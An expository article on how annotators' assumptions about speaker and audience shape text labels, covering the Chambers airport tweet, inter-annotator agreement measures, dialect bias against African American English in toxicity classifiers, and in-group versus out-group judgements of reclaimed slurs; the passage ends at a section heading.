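# Annotator background and interpretation: how assumptions about speaker, purpose and audience shape labels of text

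## What an annotator must assume before labelling a text

Text annotation means labelling pieces of writing so that computer programs can learn to assign the same labels. Annotators (also called raters, labellers, coders or crowdworkers) may have to decide whether a comment is hateful, what emotion a message expresses, or which of two chatbot answers is better. They usually see little besides the text, and rarely learn who wrote it, what the writer wanted or who was meant to read it. Many labels depend on these facts, so annotators fill them in from their own experience.

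An annotator's assumptions about the speaker, purpose and audience can change the label a text gets, as a Twitter post from January 2010 shows. Bad weather had closed Robin Hood Airport, near Doncaster in England, and a man wrote that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!" If an annotator marking posts as threats or not threats had only these words, "threat" would be a defensible label. But the writer, Paul Chambers, was a 26-year-old finance supervisor who posted under his own name and photograph. He was due to fly from that airport nine days later to meet a woman he had got to know on Twitter, and he was grumbling to about 600 followers. Given these facts, "joke" looks like the better label. If an anonymous sender with a grudge had sent the same words to the airport's security desk, "threat" would again be the sensible choice.

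Three English courts in effect labelled this post, and they did not all agree. A magistrates' court convicted Chambers of sending a menacing message. The Crown Court found the post "menacing per se" and upheld the conviction. The High Court allowed his appeal in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012). Its judges noted that he had not sent the message to anyone at the airport, that people who make terrorist threats do not usually identify themselves, and that the language and punctuation did not fit a serious warning. A manager at the airport had already graded the post "non-credible", largely because it carried the writer's name and the writer had a flight coming up. The colleague who first found it, while searching Twitter from home for mentions of the airport, could not tell whether it was a joke. An annotator is in roughly the same position as that colleague. The *assumed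 speaker* is the person an annotator thinks produced a text, whether the annotator guesses who that is or the task names them.

### From single labels to language models

An annotation project starts with a set of texts, a list of categories and some instructions, which may be a detailed rulebook or may simply ask for the annotator's own view. Several people label each text independently, and the project combines their answers, usually by majority vote for categories and by averaging for scores. The result is the *gold label*, which later users of the data treat as correct. Developers train a program on gold labels and often test it against more of them, so the test will not reveal a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole set.

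The labels reach language models by several routes. The most direct is through content classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to score new text as toxic or harmless, for example. Online platforms use these classifiers to remove posts or refer them to a human moderator. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, name two further uses in language models. Developers use toxicity detectors to filter training data and as guard models, which screen for harmful content once a system is in use. Annotators also shape chatbots by comparing answers. Reward models learn from these comparisons, and developers use the reward models' scores to train chatbots.

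A few annotators' assumptions about a speaker can affect far more text than they ever saw. If they took a phrase to come from a hostile stranger, a classifier trained on their labels can learn to associate the phrase with hostility. A filter built on that classifier would then remove friendly uses of the phrase as well.

### What speakers mean and what readers supply

In *Meaning*, a classic philosophical treatment of the difference between what a sentence means and what somebody means by it, Grice (1957) proposed that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to have some effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. What a speaker means on one occasion may differ from the standard meaning of the words. Chambers's sentence, by its standard meaning, is a threat to destroy an airport, but by his own account he meant it as a joke.

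Grice also described how hearers work out which meaning a speaker intends. They start by presuming that the speaker means what people normally convey with those words, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. If they are still in doubt, they look at the context and ask which reading would fit a purpose the speaher obviously has. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. An annotator who sees the word "pump" without knowing about the fire can only presume the normal meaning, and what is normal depends on which people the annotator has in mind.

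In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), the literary critic Stanley Fish defined interpretive communities as groups whose members share strategies, held before they begin to read, for giving a text its properties and assigning intentions to it. On this view, readers agree because they belong to the same community, and differences between communities produce regular disagreements that can be debated.

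Fish's best-known illustration comes from a classroom in Buffalo, New York, in 1971. As he tells it in *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, he had left one class's reading assignment on the blackboard as a column of scholars' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, the last with a question mark because he was unsure of the spelling. He drew a frame around the names, wrote "p. 43" above it and told his next class, who had been studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a religious poem. They interpreted it at once. Jacobs became Jacob's ladder, Rosenbaum (German for "rose tree") became the Virgin Mary, and Thorne became the crown of thorns. The students found poetic features in the list because they already believed it was a poem.

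Fish concluded from this that no text exists apart from interpretation, and that even seeing the names as a plain list takes learning. To the objection that these particular names happened to suit the exercise, he replied that the students could have done the same with any list, and he reported repeating the exercise at nine or ten universities. He conceded that "Hayes" gave the students more trouble than the other names, which suggests that the words on the board somewhat limited how they could be read. Annotation requires only the weaker claim that what readers find in a text depends a good deal on what they believe they are looking at and on the training they share. Like Fish's students, annotators who open a task titled "hate speech detection" have been told what kind of text to expect before they read it.

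Readers picture the speaker, and they may also need to picture other readers. The second idea comes from research on people who write. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, observe that people posting online cannot know who will see a post, yet need a more definite idea than "anyone" to choose words and references. Writers therefore picture an *imagined audience*, which may be entirely different from the people who actually read the post. Chambers seems to have pictured his followers, not the off-duty security manager who found his post through a search. Marwick and boyd also describe how social media collapse several audiences into one, so that friends, colleagues and strangers all receive the same words.

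Putting a post in a dataset goes further and separates it from its readers entirely. When a task asks whether a comment would offend people or drive them out of a discussion, annotators have to imagine those people. The term "imagined audience" also fits the readers an annotator has in mind when judging how a text would be received.

Berezin and colleagues conclude that toxicity classifiers usually label the wrong object, because they treat the label as a function of the text, y = f(x). They propose measuring an event instead, made up of the text x, the context C in which someone interprets it, and the audience a. They define an event as toxic when the audience perceives a breach of its norms and feels stress as a result. They say existing classifiers estimate only the breach of norms, and do so under an "assumed or averaged context". An annotator given only a bare sentence has to work from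 the same kind of context.

The proposal accepts that a vicious message in Chinese scores low if the recipient cannot read Chinese, since the recipient feels nothing. The High Court, by contrast, considered a message that is menacing by an objective standard to be menacing even if it never arrives, though it still counted the reactions of people who had read Chambers's post as evidence of the post's character. An annotation project's instructions have to specify whether annotators should consider the writer's aim, a reasonable reader or the actual recipients, because these can lead to different labels for the same text.

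### Measuring agreement

Researchers check labels by having two or more people label the same texts and measuring how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading because some matches happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), point out that two people who choose at random between two equally likely categories will agree half the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one category is rare. If 95% of posts are harmless and both annotators assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of posts, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

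An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this. The most familiar is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means they agreed less often than chance would produce.

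| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Annotator A: no | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 30 + 40 = 70 posts, so observed agreement is 0.70. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator says yes or no. Each says yes to 45% of posts and no to 55%. If they labelled at these rates without reading the posts, both would say yes 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the time and both would say no 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the time, giving a chance agreement of 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39, which means the annotators achieved about two fifths of the agreement available beyond chance.

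Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a measure of how far one can trust data to represent something worth analysing. It works for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, so it can be used when each person labels only part of a large set. It can also count two ratings that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart. For the posts above, observed disagreement is 0.30. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (90 yes and 110 no) differ, which is 2 × 90 × 110 / (200 × 199), or about 0.497. Alpha is therefore about 0.40.

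There is no firm rule for how high agreement must be. Computational linguists have often used 0.67 as the threshold, and 0.39 is well below it. James (2026) describes the verbal scales that run from "poor" to "almost perfect" in *Counting on Consensus*, and notes that researchers do not all accept their cut-offs.

A more serious limitation is that the coefficients reveal little about whether annotators are making different assumptions. In the table, the 30 disputed posts split evenly, as they might if both annotators made occasional slips. If annotator A had instead said yes to all 30 and annotator B no to all 30, because A pictures hostile strangers and B pictures friends joking, the disagreement would be systematic. Kappa would rise a little, to 0.44, because the two would now say yes at different rates and fewer matches would be expected by chance. Alpha would not change, because it pools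 the labels without regard to who gave them.

Artstein and Poesio warn that high agreement between annotators cannot establish that their labels are right, because the annotators may share the same prejudice. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, Fish goes further, arguing that agreement is evidence of a community's power and does not prove that the object is stable. The practical problem remains even if one doesn't fully accept Fish's argument, since five annotators who all miss the same joke will agree on the same wrong label.

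### What a low score can mean, and what a majority vote hides

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, when annotators get tired, click the wrong button, or hurry because the job pays by the item. Some comes from unclear instructions. Two annotators may both read Chambers's post as a joke in the form of a threat, but label it differently because the instructions leave open whether joke threats count. Other disagreement comes from different readings, where annotators agree on what a threat is but make different assumptions about what kind of person the writer is.

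*Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator, and separates random variation from systematic variation. The second distinction is probably more useful in practice. An annotator who made a mistake may well answer differently if asked again, while one who reads the post differently from others will tend to repeat the answer and to label similar posts the same way.

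Differences between annotators' labels often have mixed causes. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, distinguishes inconsistency caused by complexity and mental load from genuine disagreement in interpretation. It notes that a single tweet with several possible arguments can cause both at once. In other cases the text lacks the fact that would decide the label. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who were looking for hostility towards autistic people and met a sentence about someone who "had a bad Autism Speaks race". They did not know the event and could not tell how the writer regarded Autism Speaks, a controversial charity, so any label would have rested on a guess about both.

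A majority vote erases these differences. Suppose five people label a post and three of them choose "threat". The other two may have clicked at random, in which case the vote removed some errors. If the instructions were vague, the vote settled a question of definition that the project's designers should have settled. Or the two dissenters may have recognised an ordinary way of grumbling among friends, in which case the vote threw out the better-informed answer. In all of these cases the dataset will contain the same entry, "threat", as it would if all five had agreed.

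More elaborate methods of combining labels do not necessarily help. Xu and Jurgens trace one family of these methods to a 1979 procedure that estimates each item's true label and each annotator's error rate together. Such methods can discount people who click at random. But they also assume that every item has one true label and treat departures from it as a sign that the annotator is unreliable, so they may rate someone who is regularly the only one to understand the slang as a poor annotator. Checking for this requires the individual labels and some information about who gave them, and few public datasets include information about the annotators.

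Aggregation can even produce an answer that no annotator gave. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) raises this possibility for tasks where annotators can tick several emotions. For example, one of three annotators might tick anger and sadness for a message, another anger and fear, and the third sadness and fear. Each emotion gets two of the three votes, so a separate majority vote on each emotion puts all three in the gold label, though no annotator ticked all three.

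## How annotators judge tweets in African American English

African American English (AAE), which researchers also call African American Vernacular English or African American Language, is a variety of English with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. In AAE, "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Many but not all Black Americans speak AAE, as do some people who aren't Black. The dialect shows in the spelling and wording of tweets, so annotators can guess at a writer's background even when they know nothing else about the writer. They may also miss or ignore the dialect and read the tweet as they would anyone else's.

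Ignoring dialect causes the most trouble with words that are rude in one variety of English and ordinary in another. "I saw his ass yesterday" is an AAE way of saying "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector made by Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, scored the AAE sentence 95% and the other 6%. It scored "What's up, bro!" 7% and an AAE greeting with the n-word ending in -a 90%. Perspective's developers had trained it on labels from crowdworkers who saw only the text. Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators' insensitivity to dialect caused such gaps, and looked for signs of it in the data that researchers were using to train these systems.

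### Dialect and toxicity labels in two datasets

Twitter accounts seldom state the owner's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from the words of each tweet, using a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 60 million tweets with location data to census figures on race and ethnicity, then trained the model to learn which words were associated with each population. For a new tweet, the model estimates the probability that it is in AAE, white-aligned English, or the English of two other census groups. A tweet full of words common in Black neighbourhoods therefore gets a high AAE probability regardless of who wrote it.

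They applied the model to two collections that crowdworkers had already labelled. The 2017 Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, with at least three workers per tweet. The 2018 Founta dataset has nearly 100,000 tweets marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these, with five workers per tweet.

In the Davidson dataset, the probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the Founta dataset, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in Davidson and 0.14 for "hateful" in Founta. Annotators mostly took tweets in AAE to be rude rather than hateful.

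Sap and colleagues checked whether the correlations depended on any single word by removing the tweets containing each word in the vocabulary in turn and recalculating. Almost all of the results held. The exception was the "hateful" label, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word ending in -a.

The way tweets are collected can produce a correlation of this kind before any annotator reads them. The Davidson team found the tweets in its 2017 dataset by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary, and annotators marked 77% of the results as offensive. The AAE tweets in the dataset are therefore mostly ones that contain a listed term. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), a later audit also led by Thomas Davidson, acknowledges that the search over-sampled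 AAE because some of the listed words were common in it. The Founta team started from a random sample and then added tweets with Hatebase terms and negative sentiment, so its correlation is a little harder to attribute to the search, though the search could still explain some of it.

### What classifiers learned from the labels

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset. These were small neural networks that predate the wide use of large language models, so their error rates are now of historical interest. The results still show how a pattern in labels can become stronger when a model is trained on those labels.

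The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags as harmful. For example, the false positive rate for the label "offensive" is the share of tweets without that label that the classifier marked as offensive.

| Classifier's mistaken label | Tweets in AAE | Tweets in white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (Davidson dataset) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (Founta dataset) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
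| "None" (Davidson dataset) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| "None" (Founta dataset) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The mistakes ran in opposite directions. Both classifiers were too quick to flag AAE tweets and too quick to pass white-aligned ones.

These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so a friendly tweet that both the annotators and the classifier took for offensive counts as a correct prediction. By this standard the Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because annotators had labeled so many of the AAE tweets offensive that predicting "offensive" was usually correct. The 46.3% measures how often the classifier called AAE tweets offensive when the annotators had not. It probably rests on few tweets, since the test portion held only about 3,700 and most of those were labeled offensive.

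The gap also appeared in tweets that nobody had picked for their vocabulary. In a general collection of 56 million tweets, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. Sap and colleagues then used tweets from survey participants who reported their own race, which avoids relying on the dialect model. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. A smaller gap makes sense here, since Black users do not write every tweet in AAE.

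### Swear words, grammar and the label "offensive"

Calling these gaps bias requires knowing how offensive the tweets really were. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, and said that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms for profanity. Someone who rejects that assumption can attribute the gaps to a real difference in how people tweet.

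Davidson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing tweets that share a word. They trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets and applied them to 1.1 million tweets from users who write mostly in AAE and 14.5 million from users who write mostly in white-aligned English. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets with the n-word ending in -a, and again using only those with "bitch". A ratio of 2 in the table means that a classifier applied the label to AAE users' tweets twice as often as to the other group's tweets.

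| Dataset and label | All tweets | With the n-word ending in -a | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Founta, "abusive" | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |

Most of the ratios shrink a great deal, and some reverse. For tweets containing the n-word, the ratio shrinks because the Davidson classifier put over 99% of them into one of the two bad categories, whichever group the user belonged to, so the rates for the two groups could hardly differ.

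The word appeared in 2.25% of AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of other users' tweets, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, those differences would create a gap of only about 3.3 percentage points. The whole gap, counting "offensive" and "hate speech" together, was 13.8 points, so the two words can account for at most about a quarter of it, and other features of the tweets must account for the rest.

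Swear words seem to account for many of the offensive and abusive labels that classifiers give to tweets in African American English (AAE). In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained more modern classifiers on the Davidson and Founta data and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then took roughly 6,000 tweets with swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder one. The share that the Davidson classifier marked offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that the Founta classifier marked abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%. AAE grammar made little difference. Tweets with features such as the habitual "be" or double negatives got the label "offensive" about as often as AAE tweets in general, at between 25% and 29%.

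Even with the swear words replaced, 64.1% is still more than twice the rate for the whole AAE collection. The substitutions may be part of the reason. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. In other cases the substitute was hardly neutral. For example, "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt", and the Davidson classifier labelled both offensive. The grammar test is also limited, because it compared AAE tweets only with one another and not with the same sentences in standard English.

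If swear words account for much of the effect, annotators may not have misjudged any of the writers. Harris and colleagues describe "offensive language" in the Davidson scheme as covering any text with profanity, whether or not it does harm. Under that definition, "I saw his ass yesterday" is offensive no matter who wrote it. The Davidson workers, however, had instructions to judge the whole tweet in context, not by particular words. They had to infer that context themselves, and the meaning of "ass" depends on who wrote the sentence.

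### Telling annotators about the speaker

Sap and colleagues tested this by keeping the tweets the same and changing what annotators knew about the writer. They called the method *priming*, psychologists' term for giving people a cue before they make a judgement. They drew 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, spread across dialects and labels, and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers rated each tweet in each of three conditions, and each condition had its own workers.

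The 110 workers in the control condition saw only that "a Twitter user" had tweeted the text. The 143 workers in the dialect condition also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, and the 81 in the race condition saw the writer's likely race. All workers answered no, maybe or yes to whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The answers for AAE tweets were as follows.

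| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| | Race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| | Race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

In these means, "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For "offensive to anyone", the control condition has a mean of 0.425 + 0.5 × 0.251 = 0.55. The dialect condition has a mean of 0.331 + 0.5 × 0.227 = 0.44, and the race condition 0.301 + 0.5 × 0.284, also 0.44. The two primed groups had the same mean but a slightly different mix of answers. Workers shown the dialect answered "no" more often than those shown the likely race, who gave fewer "yes" answers and more "maybe" answers.

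When workers rated whether a tweet offended them personally, only the race condition significantly lowered the mean rating. In every condition, they were more likely to say that a tweet might offend someone than that it offended them, so the wording of the question affects the ratings as well as the speaker.

The fall from 0.55 to 0.44 is large enough to change labels, since a tweet with three "yes" votes out of five loses its majority if one vote changes. But it is far from a complete reversal, because workers who read that the writer was probably Black still answered "yes" in 30.1% of the ratings on whether the tweet could offend anyone.

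Besides naming the speaker, the experiment gave workers in the primed conditions guidance on rating expressions that cause much of the trouble in labeling. Workers read in the added instructions that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", with the n-word ending in -a and the suffix "-ass" as examples of harmless usage. The race condition also included solved examples, such as "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", marked as written by a Black person and not toxic. Some workers may therefore simply have followed the guidance when they rated similar tweets.

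Workers also had other reasons to give the answers that seemed to be wanted. Sap and colleagues point out that people's wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers, and a page that mentions race is likely to bring out that wish. The printed instructions also warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might face a limit on further tasks. Some workers may still have come to read the tweets differently. A worker who learns that "ass" works almost like a pronoun in AAE has learned something true and ought to rate the tweet differently. But the study's design gives no way to distinguish that worker from one who still finds the tweet crude but gives the expected answer.

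About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and the published results do not break the effect down by race. Speakers of AAE would presumably have less to learn from the priming. Sap and colleagues also do not report how the priming affected ratings of white-aligned tweets, so it may have made workers rate all tweets more leniently. Their significance tests may overstate the strength of the evidence. Each control worker gave about 61 ratings on average (1,351 × 5 / 110), and a standard t-test treats ratings from one habitually strict worker as if they came from 61 different people.

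The experiment does show that the ratings depended on more than the text. Annotators rated the same tweets as less offensive when they had information about the speaker and the dialect, and annotators of the original datasets had no such information.

### Annotators' race, politics and attitudes

Even if most of the workers were white, Black annotators might not have solved the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, examined who finds AAE offensive and why. It reports two studies in the United States, each strong where the other is weak.

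In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE without vulgar words, five with swearing but no AAE, and five with anti-Black content. The other study was closer to a normal labelling project, with 173 annotators and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The AAE posts in this study could contain swear words and the n-word.

Participants also answered questions on seven attitudes: support for free offensive speech, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, language purism, empathy and altruism. On the racist beliefs scale, for example, they rated how far they agreed that discrimination against minorities "is no longer a problem in the United States". One statement on the purism scale was that there is such a thing as "good proper English". The smaller group of annotators answered only one question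 per scale.

In the 15-post study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, contrary to the team's prediction. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations. This does not prove that race makes no difference. Only 13% of the 641 participants, about 83 people, were Black, and with groups of that size the study would miss a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations more often than not. Race is also a poor proxy for knowing the dialect, and Black Americans differ in their views of AAE.

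None of the attitudes predicted offensiveness ratings for the five clean AAE posts either. People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more *racist*, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

The results were clearer for the larger set of posts, which Sap and colleagues analyzed with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that can account for some annotators giving higher ratings than others overall. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). Traditionalists also rated them as more offensive (0.14), as did annotators with more racist beliefs (0.13), though the latter effect narrowly missed significance. The largest coefficient (0.47) was for posts containing the n-word ending in -a, which conservatives were considerably more likely to call racist.

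The difference between the two studies fits the evidence on swear words. When AAE posts had no vulgar words, annotators disagreed little about how offensive they were, and annotators' traits hardly mattered. When the posts could contain vulgar words, annotators' politics and traditionalism mattered more. Some of that may have nothing to do with AAE, because in the 15-post study conservatives and traditionalists also took more offence at swearing in posts that weren't in AAE.

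A dislike of swearing would therefore raise ratings of AAE even among annotators with no view on Black speakers. Racist beliefs could also raise them, and the two effects are hard to separate because conservatism, traditionalism and racist beliefs were correlated in this sample (0.70 between conservatism and racist beliefs). In either case, recruiting annotators by race alone would leave much of this variation unaddressed.

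### Labels from people who speak the dialect

Sap and colleagues needed their assumption about equal toxicity because their 2019 work had no labels from AAE speakers to serve as a standard. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues collected such labels, but for emotions instead of offensiveness. They scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles, posted between 2010 and 2014, for the density of AAE features, and had 12 annotators label 875 of them for anger, joy and five other emotions. Three annotators, the *in-group*, were African Americans fluent in AAE, and the other nine, the *out-group*, did not speak it. For tweets dense in AAE, only the in-group's labels counted toward the standard.

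By that standard, emotion classifiers wrongly labeled tweets as angry. SpanEmo, a widely used classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on tweets with little AAE and 60% on tweets with a lot. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made far fewer such mistakes overall, but its false positive rate was still 2.8 times as high on tweets with a lot of AAE as on tweets with little. It also failed to detect joy four times as often in the tweets with a lot of AAE.

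In-group annotators marked more emotion, including anger, on AAE tweets than out-group annotators did, with disgust the only exception. Out-group ratings were most strongly associated with the n-word, whereas in-group ratings were most strongly associated with a grammatical feature, the "done" in "she done left already". The models' labels were also closely associated with profanity, and for joy, anger and disgust they agreed more with out-group annotators than with in-group ones. This is what one would expect if swear words are a weaker clue to emotion for people who hear them used in many moods.

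Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" instead of gold because three people cannot represent all speakers of a dialect. The comparison is also uneven, since one or two in-group annotators labelled each AAE-dense tweet, while the other tweets had an average of 3.4 annotators from both groups. This difference could explain some of the gap in error rates. Even so, the study uses the judgement of AAE speakers instead of assuming what AAE tweets express.

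### Dialect bias in newer systems

Direct tests of current moderation systems on AAE seem scarce. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) still relies on the 2019 studies for its account of the dialect penalty, and its tests of five moderation systems cover eleven languages but not AAE. There is more evidence on large language models, which now do much of the labelling that crowdworkers used to do.

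In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. Even with models in place of crowdworkers, the classifiers assigned AAE tweets to categories such as hate or abuse more often than tweets in standard American English, and had higher false positive rates on the AAE tweets.

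Language models can also react to dialect without any mention of who is speaking. In hate speech classification, *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that dialect markers in the text changed models' answers more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did. Larger models' answers changed less, so error rates from older or smaller models may not apply to the newest ones.

A preference for standard English also appears outside moderation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in AAE and mainstream white English. The models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on the AAE texts, and they often scored an AAE text below its counterpart. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested were more likely to continue real AAE tweets in standard English than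 in AAE. Grammar was the strongest trigger, whereas Harris and colleagues had found that it hardly affected hate speech labels. The two results are compatible because a system may correct a double negative without labeling it as an insult. A model could therefore stop flagging AAE as toxic but still treat it as a mistake.

Okpala and Cheng also primed their language models by adding dialect information to the prompt. Similar information had made human workers in 2019 less likely to give AAE tweets a bad label, but it made the models more likely to do so. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the human workers had also read that certain words are harmless in AAE and may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Still, naming the dialect evidently does not correct a label by itself. Its effect probably depends on what the annotator, human or machine, already associates with people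 who write that way.

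## Slurs and remarks about minorities, by assumed speaker and by reader

A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to a group. Members of the group sometimes use the word among themselves as a friendly or proud name, which linguists call *reclamation*. "Queer" was once an insult, and many of its former targets now use it to describe themselves. The n-word ending in -a, which lay behind many of the disputed labels for tweets in African American English, is another example. A gay man may greet his friends with the same anti-gay slur that a stranger shouts from a car. An annotator who has only the text must guess which kind of person wrote it, and the guess may depend on whether anyone has used the word against the annotator.

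### The same post from a member and from an outsider

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how much the speaker matters by having the same people label each post twice. They first assumed that the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to (the in-group), then that the writer did not (the out-group).

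The QueerReclaimLex dataset is based on three million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. The researchers picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that Detoxify, a popular toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another ___ coworker", and filled them with eight different terms. Six transgender and non-binary annotators from the network Queer in AI labelled the resulting posts "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain", with two annotators per post.

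They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when the speaker was in-group and 82.4% when the speaker was out-group.

The instructions explain part of this gap. Their definition of harm listed eleven things a post might do, nine of which counted only if an out-group member did them. These nine included using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and stereotyping one. The other two, causing a reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, counted for any speaker. An annotator who followed the definition exactly could therefore label an in-group member's insult harmful only if it also did one of those two things.

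The out-group figure also has a weakness. For 464 of the posts, both annotators agreed that the wording, such as "some of us", showed that the writer belonged to the group. To suppose that an outsider wrote such a post, they had to imagine somebody pretending to belong, so their answers for these posts are a poor guide to how they would judge posts that outsiders really write.

Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 posts that one annotator called harmful and the other harmless, about a tenth of the 872 posts that 109 templates and eight terms would produce. For the remaining posts, they report 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.80 with an in-group speaker, and 69.5% and 0.60 with an out-group speaker. These kappas are too high for the ordinary formula. A kappa of 0.80 at 83% agreement would require chance agreement of only 15%, but it should be well over half when most labels are "not harmful".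 The kappas would fit a version of the formula that counts "uncertain" as partial agreement with either other label, calculated after the 88 posts were removed. If so, they show good agreement only on posts where the annotators did not directly contradict each other.

The contrast between the speakers is still informative, because the definition cannot produce 82.4% by itself. An outsider's post had to do one of the listed things to count as harmful, and annotators found no harm in many posts that did none of them. They were less likely to find harm when the outsider was quoting a slur, recalling an incident, discussing the word or answering someone who had used it, but they were also less sure of themselves. They labeled posts of these kinds "uncertain" 221 times with an out-group speaker and 82 times with an in-group one. Annotators also found harm in some in-group speakers' posts, mostly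 where the speaker applied the slur to other people, and never where the speaker was recalling an incident.

The same annotators usually labeled the same words differently depending on the speaker. An ordinary dataset can store only one of those labels.

Dorn and colleagues then tested five automatic systems, including the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, all now several generations old. Judging by the published error rates, annotators had found only about 15 of the 464 posts with an obvious in-group writer harmful. GPT-3.5 caught 14 of those, but only about 5% of the posts it flagged were harmful, so it must have flagged around 280 posts, including more than half of the harmless ones. When the prompt stated that an in-group member had written the post, the number flagged fell to around 170. In Okpala and Cheng's experiment, by contrast, naming the dialect made models more likely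 to flag tweets in African American English. Dorn and colleagues' prompts also contained the long definition of harm, which gave the models a reason to treat an in-group speaker more leniently.

### When the annotator belongs to the group

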